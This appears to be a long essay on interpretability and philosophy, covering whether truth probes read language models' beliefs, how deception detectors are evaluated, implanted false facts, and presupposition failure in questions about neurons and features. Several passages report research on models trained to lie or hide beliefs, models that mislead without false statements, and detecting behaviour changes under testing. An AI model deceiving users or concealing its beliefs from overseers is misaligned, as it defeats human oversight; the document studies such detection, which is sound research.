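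The theorems do not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. So Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would pick up an irrelevant feature in practice. They gave Chinchilla 70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS and two other methods that use no labels dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly instead. To do so, a probe has to give a high probability to "positive" followed by "Shed" and to "negative" followed by "Banana", so the activations must contain a direction for that combination.

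A second experiment used a more realistic distractor than text ending in "Banana". When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never gave her opinion of the text. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. The other methods were mostly accurate in this experiment.

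Alice is a problem for any method of this kind because representing what various people think would probably help a model predict human writing, and one person's opinions can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, including the views of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They also admit that their probes may not have represented Alice's opinion at all. In the experiment where the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether two words in the prompt matched.

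*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as implicitly assuming that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge. The experiments with distractors refute that assumption. They are much weaker evidence against the assumption that the model has beliefs, because a probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of them, so the information about the reviews was still in the model's activations.

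### Negated statements

Probes trained on labelled statements can fail when those statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 truth probe using Meta's LLaMA 30B and thousands of statements labelled true or false. Probes trained on other subjects classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same kind of probe scored only 37% to 41%. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would be right about a negated statement exactly when it was wrong about the original, so it would score about 18%. The actual scores fell between that and the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score to between 53% and 60%.

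Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some property that accompanies truth in the training data. They do not identify the property, but one that would produce this pattern is how often a statement's words occur together, which reflects what text is likely rather than what the model believes.

This was a failure of particular probes. *Truth is Universal* addresses it and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. However, high accuracy alone does not establish that a classifier detects the model's beliefs.

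### Four standards for a belief

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) propose four standards for judging whether a model represents beliefs. They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses, with other information, to work out its output. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

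*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Truth probes often do well on this criterion. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where the truth is usually also what scientists accept and what most Westerners believe. A probe that tracked either of those instead of truth would score about as well.

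*Coherence* requires beliefs to be roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". The probes that failed on negation do badly by this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein report that CCS also broke down on reworded sentences with negations, even though it was trained for coherence. Coherence cannot identify beliefs by itself either, because "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent property.

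The standard of *uniformity* is that one way of decoding should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The evidence is mildly unfavourable. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false could differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical standard. A representation that appears scattered when read with a linear probe might appear uniform with a better decoder.

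The last standard, *use*, is the hardest to test. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it used the representation as a belief. Researchers have altered supposed truth directions and checked the effect on true-or-false answers, which is a narrower test. Such results need caution, because Wang and Veitch found that editing random attention heads can make a model just as truthful as targeted edits do. There is also no general test of use, because the effects of a belief depend on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would say different things.

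Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets the four standards, in which case they think talk of belief would not help much. They leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time. Anyone who wants to detect lies needs to answer this question, because the usual evidence for a lie comes from a different conversation.

### When is a false answer a lie?

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset, which counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This label is right only if the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

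Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model may not be lying when it contradicts what it says in another context. They gave Google's Gemini an opening instruction saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. Without the instruction, it says it is Gemini, so comparing its answers across contexts would lead us to count "I am Qwen" as a lie. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and they think the instruction changed what it believed about itself. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, which counts against the simpler explanation that Gemini was just following instructions.

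Other false answers look more like acting. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that everything was secure, and also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation. When they told it on MASK prompts that it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its usual identity.

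In a third case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help him build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting his plan. A model trying to deceive him would probably not have said so. It may have wanted to refuse, if a model can be said to want anything, and given a wrong letter because the prompt allowed only a letter.

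Detecting statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of whether it means to deceive, still requires knowing what it believes. This approach also misses deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead in this way.

Another option is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used this to check the hidden beliefs of 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, then tested four lie detectors on them. When models were prompted to lie, all four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought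 still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were readable in the chain of thought. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by writing many documents set in a world where some false claim is true, then training the model further on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models hold the claims afterwards. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarizes the earlier paper's finding that an implanted fact can behave much like genuine knowledge, but remains brittle if it contradicts basic knowledge of the world. The question "Does the model believe what we trained it on?" therefore has no general answer.

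Implanting a false claim worked best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. It mattered much less how realistic the documents looked or how credible their sources seemed. If the model were weighing evidence, we would expect the credibility of the sources to matter more. This is only a weak objection to calling the result a belief, since people also come to believe things they hear often enough.

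Smith and colleagues point out that an implanted belief is no easier to verify than any other. Researchers still have to check that the training worked, and if they have also trained the model to conceal the belief, they cannot just ask the model. A belief that affects more than the model's assertions is easier to check. For example, a model trained to believe that the user is a woman but not to say so may still treat the user differently.

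### The case for attributing beliefs

Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but we track the truth about many things because doing so helps us survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth also helps to predict text. Language models may therefore have beliefs, and we need experiments to find out whether they do.

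Smith and colleagues use a less demanding standard for belief, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. A programmer who says Gemini "thinks" the project uses the wrong tool, and fixes the problem by correcting the prompt, has made a successful prediction of this kind. On this view, the model could have beliefs even if every truth probe failed, because no particular internal state has to represent them.

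Beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour alone because predicting an action takes both a belief and a desire. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour whether it has noticed unattended food. With a language model we are often unsure of both, and a model that only converses takes no actions that could contradict its words. Several sets of beliefs may also predict the same behaviour. If someone says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Dennett's view therefore makes it easier to accept the assumption that the model has beliefs, but gives less support to the assumption that exactly one account of them is correct.

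The case is stronger for language agents, programs built around a language model that store their information and plans as written sentences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories imply that these agents can have beliefs and desires. One is Jerry Fodor's demanding theory, which requires a believer to have an internal language of thought. In a language agent, that language is English. The argument doesn't cover every theory, since some tie belief to the way human minds are organized. It also relies on written records that a language model on its own doesn't keep.

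Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to look for *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, since it might represent a war as something that has happened or as a goal. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. It would cover active attitudes, which he expects to find in activations, and inactive ones such as stored beliefs, which he expects to find in weights.

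Chalmers avoids arguing about whether AI systems have minds by allowing for *generalized* attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also expects that researchers may have to replace "belief" with more precise categories. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that the term is crude even for people.

If the standard for belief is low enough for a thermostat to meet, few would deny that language models have belief-like states, but the other assumptions are as doubtful as before. If someone tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a thought log would have to record whether Gemini believes this or only supposes it, and Smith and colleagues needed several experiments to reach even a tentative view on that question. Producing a thought log also requires discovering which propositions the system represents, whereas a truth probe only classifies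 statements that a researcher supplies.

### Narrower questions

Researchers who don't want to take a side can ask what a model treats as true under a given prompt. This question doesn't assume that the model's view is the same under every prompt, so they can study how much the view changes when they reword the prompt, assign a different character or invite the model to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suggest measuring whether a model's behavior changes when it is more obvious that the model is being tested. This measurement requires no claim about belief.

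Questions about probes can also be narrow enough to have an answer whether or not the probe reads beliefs. Two examples are "Does this probe separate true statements from false ones on subjects and sentence forms that were not in its training data?" and "Does changing this direction change the model's advice, as well as its answers to true-or-false questions?"

Answering these questions would not settle whether the model lied about the bridge. But an engineer who learns that most other prompts produce the answer that the bridge is unsafe has a good reason to inspect the bridge, whatever the model believes.

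## Must a question with a false presupposition be rejected?

When researchers learn that a concept is spread over many neurons, they seem to have good reason to reject the question of which neuron represents it. The argument for rejection has three premises:

1. A question with a false presupposition has no true direct answer.
2. If a question has no true direct answer, the right response is a correction.
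3. This question has a false presupposition.

The first premise is true by definition, because every direct answer implies the presupposition. The other two can be challenged. The words may express a weaker question that presupposes nothing false, and a reply that assumes a false presupposition may still give the asker true information.

### One neuron or all of them

Someone locked out of an office who asks "Who has a key?" needs only one name, while a security manager who asks the same question wants a complete list. Linguists call these the mention-some and mention-all readings, and theories of questions differ over which kind of reply counts as an answer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks who is coming for dinner, and the guests are Paul and Nina. Under Hamblin's theory, "Paul is coming" counts as an answer. Under a later theory by Jeroen Groenendijk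 and Martin Stokhof, answers must be exhaustive, so the answer is "Only Paul and Nina are coming."

Suppose that neurons 3 and 8 each represent French text on their own. On the mention-all reading, the direct answers to "Which neuron represents French?" are "only neuron 3 does", "only neuron 8 does" and so on, all of which are false. On the mention-some reading, "neuron 3 does" and "neuron 8 does" are both true, and the question presupposes only that at least one neuron represents French. The question therefore has a false presupposition to correct only if the asker means "only" without saying it.

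Whether the charitable reading is fair depends on how the asker will use the answer. Monitoring neuron 3 is enough to flag French text, but someone who wants to stop the network from processing French also needs to know about neuron 8.

The wording of an answer can also carry a presupposition. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* describes a test for this. If you say "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", a listener can object, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to object "I didn't know you were going to the airport", since that is what you were telling them. Someone who reads about "the French neuron" could object that they didn't know there was only one. A researcher who meant the weaker question should therefore report "a neuron that represents French".

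If neurons represent French only jointly, the charitable reading must be even weaker, such as "Name one neuron that helps represent French." This may have too many true answers. A typical direction has some weight on almost every neuron, so a neuron picked at random would probably qualify. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, neuron 1 helps represent all three, so naming it gives no information specific to any one of them. Asking which neurons contribute most is more useful.

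A researcher might also say that the question was always conditional and meant "If one neuron represents French, which one is it?" The encyclopedia gives the example "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply that Ann isn't coming disposes of this question without giving the yes or no the asker hoped for, and "No single neuron represents French" disposes of the researcher's question in the same way. On this reading the researcher assumed nothing false, but still doesn't get the name of a neuron.

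### Replies that inform anyway

"The King of France is bald" seems neither true nor false, because France has no king. But in the 1950s the philosopher P. F. Strawson noticed that other statements with false presuppositions can be judged quite easily. Yablo discusses three of his examples:

- A seller says "The lodger next door has offered me twice that sum", but there is no lodger next door. The buyer can fairly reply that this is false.
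- Someone in Oxford says that the Waynflete Professor of Logic is older than he is. No such post exists, and he has confused the titles of two professors. If both are older than he is, the remark seems correct.
- "The United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties" seems true, although the speaker has the wrong name for the House of Representatives.

Yablo calls a presupposition's failure catastrophic if it prevents the statement from making any claim we can judge true or false. When the failure is not catastrophic, he identifies the surviving claim by asking what one would have to add to the presupposition to reach the original statement. Suppose Hilda thinks *Principia Mathematica*, which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell wrote together, had a single author. She says, "The author of *Principia Mathematica* was born in France." Adding either "some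 author of it was born in France" or "all authors of it were born in France" to "it had a single author" gives her statement. Both additions are false, which explains why her statement seems false and not merely confused.

Yablo thinks the surviving claim combines the "some" and "all" claims. In a variant, Hilda knows that Whitehead once lived on Bates Street and says that the author lived there. The "some" claim is now true, but her statement still seems false, so the "all" claim must be part of what she said.

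Yablo's account of statements also covers direct answers to questions, since these are statements. The answer "The neuron that represents French is in layer 5" presupposes that there is only one such neuron. If there are three and all of them are in layer 5, what the answer says apart from that presupposition is still true. But if neurons 3 and 8 both represent French, the answer "The neuron that represents French is neuron 3" is right about one and wrong about the other. When the assumption of uniqueness fails, an answer can still make a true claim if it gives a property that all the items share, but not if it picks out one of them. It may therefore be right to answer "Which layer is it in?" even when "Which neuron is it?" should be corrected.

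The same test applies to Meng and colleagues' answer that the model stores facts in its middle MLP layers. That answer is still correct if several of those layers share a fact, but not if attention heads in later layers also hold part of it, as the results of Geva and colleagues suggest.

When a sentence assumes that something exists and it doesn't, less of the claim tends to be left. "The King of France is sitting in this chair" still implies that someone is sitting in the chair, so it seems false if the chair is empty. "The King of France is bald" has no similar consequence to check. Suppose that language models have no beliefs, and someone says that a model believes a bridge is unsafe. Without the assumption that the model has beliefs, it isn't clear what claim is left. Perhaps the model usually outputs that the bridge is unsafe, but that seems to be a different claim rather than part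 of the original one.

There is no simple rule for finding the remainder. In an example from *Conversational Exculpature* where the subtraction seems easy, removing "Sherlock Holmes wears a deerstalker" from "Ellen wore the same type of hat as Sherlock Holmes" leaves "Ellen wore a deerstalker". But the paper calls the general idea of logical subtraction "notoriously nebulous", and finds that a later account by Yablo did not resolve all the difficulties.

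An answer can also be useful because it is nearly true. Suppose a feature's direction has weights of 0.98, 0.14 and 0.14 on neurons 1, 2 and 3. When only this feature is active, neuron 1 supplies about 96% of the reading along that direction, so "neuron 1 represents the feature" is a good approximation. If the direction instead has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, each neuron supplies only 1% of the reading, and the claim that any one of them represents the feature isn't even approximately true.

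Even the good approximation, that neuron 1 represents the feature, is nearly true for someone who wants to read the feature but badly wrong for someone who wants to remove it. If someone erases neuron 1, the other two neurons still respond whenever the feature is on, and a later layer could recover the feature by giving them larger weights.

Yablo quotes a similar example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Some people debate whether to vote for Daniels or O'Leary for President, but the candidates turn out to be Nixon and Muskie. The debaters wasted their time if they wanted to decide how to vote, but the mistake matters little if they wanted to compare the characters of Daniels and O'Leary.

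The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that a correction should replace every other reply. It is more plausible if it means only that a reply should not leave the asker with a false belief that affects what they do next. The reply "Neurons 3 and 8 both do" meets this requirement and gives the asker the information they wanted.

### Learning from a question that fails

Trying to answer a question can be the best way to discover that its presupposition is false. In their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson defend two assumptions as research heuristics, even though they may prove false. Decomposition assumes that a system's behaviour results from separate operations, and localization assumes that particular parts of the system carry them out. Scientists often begin with the simplest version, in which one part does everything.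 The way this version fails can show them how the parts work together.

Chemists studying fermentation learned that their question had a false presupposition partly by pursuing it. In 1897 Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he attributed this to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. The question "Which enzyme ferments sugar?" has a false presupposition, because about a dozen enzymes act in sequence. Chemists went on studying the juice as if it contained one, and in 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young separated it into two portions and found that neither fermented sugar alone, though the two did when recombined. Chemists who rejected Buchner's question in 1897 would have had no evidence for a better one.

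The search for single-meaning neurons was similarly productive because it turned up the polysemantic neurons that superposition was meant to explain. Researchers have recently returned to neurons as units of analysis, so rejecting them for good would also have been premature.

This defence works only if the method can show that the presupposition is false. Harden and Young's experiment could have shown that one portion was solely responsible, but it showed the opposite. The search for knowledge neurons does not test its presupposition, because its procedure returns a handful of neurons almost regardless of what the model's recall of the fact depends on.

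### Lesions in rats and in a microprocessor

The psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades looking for the place where the brain stores a memory, and summed up the search in a 1950 paper, *In Search of the Engram*. He trained rats to run mazes, removed parts of the cortex and tested what they remembered. How much they forgot depended mainly on how much tissue he had removed, and much less on where. He concluded that the memory had no single location in the cortex.

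Lashley's method could give a negative answer, but that answer had more than one explanation. A rat can learn a maze by sight, touch and smell, so it might have several local memories, any of which would still help it after the others were gone. In that case, the only false assumption was that there was just one memory. The result also didn't apply to every kind of memory. In the 1980s Richard Thompson and his colleagues taught rabbits to blink at a tone, and found that damage to a small part of the cerebellum abolished the learned blink, so it would have been a mistake to reject the question "Where is the memory?" for all learning.

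Lesions can also point to a location when there isn't one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. The simulation tracked all 3,510 transistors and ran three video games, which served as the chip's behaviours. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found that some were necessary for one game to start but not for the other two.

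These transistors carry out small, general operations that any program can use, but because only one of the games happened to depend on them, someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they were responsible for that game. The question "Which transistor produces this game?" is about the wrong unit, but the experiment still returns a list of candidates. Jonas and Kording found that many approaches in neuroscience, if used naively, do not lead to a meaningful understanding of the chip. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* emphasizes that engineers already knew how the processor works, which made the failure visible. Jonas and Kording therefore recommend testing methods on artifacts that people already understand, as Miller and colleagues later did with a compiled transformer.

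The comparison with neural networks is limited because engineers design a processor's parts to be general enough to run any program, whereas training may give a network some parts that serve a particular task. The experiment shows that lesions can suggest a false location, but a researcher would need other evidence to conclude that a particular ablation result did so.

### Changing what counts as an answer

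Readers can be too charitable towards a question. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1987) made a similar complaint about van Fraassen's account of why-questions, in which a relevance relation determines what sort of reason can answer the question. They argued that he places no real limits on this relation, so that "almost anything can explain almost anything".

*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) describes Kitcher and Salmon's example, the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on some other day that year. If the relevance relation is the influence of the stars, then a true description of the positions of the stars and planets on that day counts as a relevant answer, and astrological theory might even predict the date from it. Kitcher and Salmon say that the proper response is to reject the question, but that van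 Fraassen has no grounds for doing so.

A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, although either can be calculated from the other. Van Fraassen tells a story in which the shadow explains the height, because the owner wanted the tower's shadow to reach a certain place. Kitcher and Salmon do not deny that context matters, and they seem to accept that this can happen, but they want an objective limit on what context can do.

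Following the philosopher Alan Richardson, Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen does set a limit. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first determines which factors are candidates, and context then selects among them. Accepted science excludes the influence of the stars, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy too. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

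Questions that begin with "which" or "where" have no relevance relation, but people can make them answerable in a similar way by redefining a word. If "represents" means "has the highest correlation with the property on these 100 inputs", then "Which neuron represents this property?" has a true answer in any network, unless two neurons tie. If "stored" means "editable", a fact will usually be stored somewhere. The closest parallel is a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. Under its conditions, the answer to "Does the network implement this algorithm?" is always "yes" if any alignment map is allowed.

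Van Fraassen's limit helps less with interpretability than with astrology. Lloyd and Anderson accept that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding the influence of the stars ought not to reject the question about Kennedy. They argue that we can determine which relations are objective only through our theories. But interpretability has few settled theories. There is no accepted account of what it takes for a neuron to represent something, so accepted science excludes few definitions.

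One remedy is to adopt requirements for the key word before looking at the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take three from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property only if

- they carry information about it, so that a probe can predict it;
- the model uses that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task;
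- they can misrepresent it, so that patching in the information can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't.

A neuron that merely has the highest correlation in a random network would meet at most the first requirement. Someone still has to decide which probe to use and how much worse the model has to get. But the requirements allow the answer "none of them", which the definition based on the highest correlation rules out.

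### Is there one true description?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers often assume, without examining it, that a network divides into parts in one correct way, the "One True Decomposition". Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, looks like a problem only if one of the dictionaries has to be the right one. Biologists are used to having several descriptions of the same thing, none of which is the single correct one. They can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in one mechanism, then explain it by another mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane.

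Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They don't use the logic of questions, but in its terms they reject the assumption in "What are the network's parts?" that there is a unique set of parts, and replace the question with one about usefulness. Not every decomposition is acceptable by this standard, since a dictionary whose latents don't help predict the model's behavior is a poor one for almost any purpose.

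"Feature" can also mean two things. It can mean something inside the model, such as a direction, or the property that this internal item represents, such as being a curve. Philosophers call the first a *vehicle* and the second its *content*. Someone who asks "What are the model's features?" could therefore want to know which properties the model represents or which of its internal parts represent them. The two answers can differ, because two dictionaries with different directions might still pick out many of the same properties. The best response is to ask which one the speaker means.

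Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more sympathetic to the idea of a single correct account. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealized explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its output. To argue that ur-explanations exist, they adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network that predicts new data well would similarly be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world, and that an explanation that predicts the network's activations at every layer probably describes what the network does.

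They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the no-miracles argument supports this much less. Two explanations could both predict the activations, and if they described the same computation in different terms, it would be no miracle that both succeeded. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed their tests on a single small network. Their tests were less strict than matching the activations at every layer, so a stricter test might eliminate some of those explanations, but the argument doesn't guarantee that only one would remain.

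Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation to give depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour requires more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. So even if every network has one ur-explanation, "What is the best explanation of this network?" has no single answer until the asker specifies a purpose.

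They identify another assumption behind the whole field, that people can understand the concepts that matter to a network's behaviour. Every direct answer to "What does this neuron represent?" names a concept in human language. If the neuron represents an "alien concept", one that no explanation could help people understand, all those answers are false. This would be worse than lacking the concept of entropy, which a person can learn.

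Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but they do not analyse the presuppositions of researchers' questions. They state the assumption that there are few or no important alien concepts as a conjecture. They do not argue for it, but ask others to make it precise and prove it. They add that a convincing argument against it should lead researchers to reconsider their work. Nobody has yet produced such an argument, so "What does this neuron represent?" remains a reasonable question, even though for some neurons it may have no answer that a person could understand.
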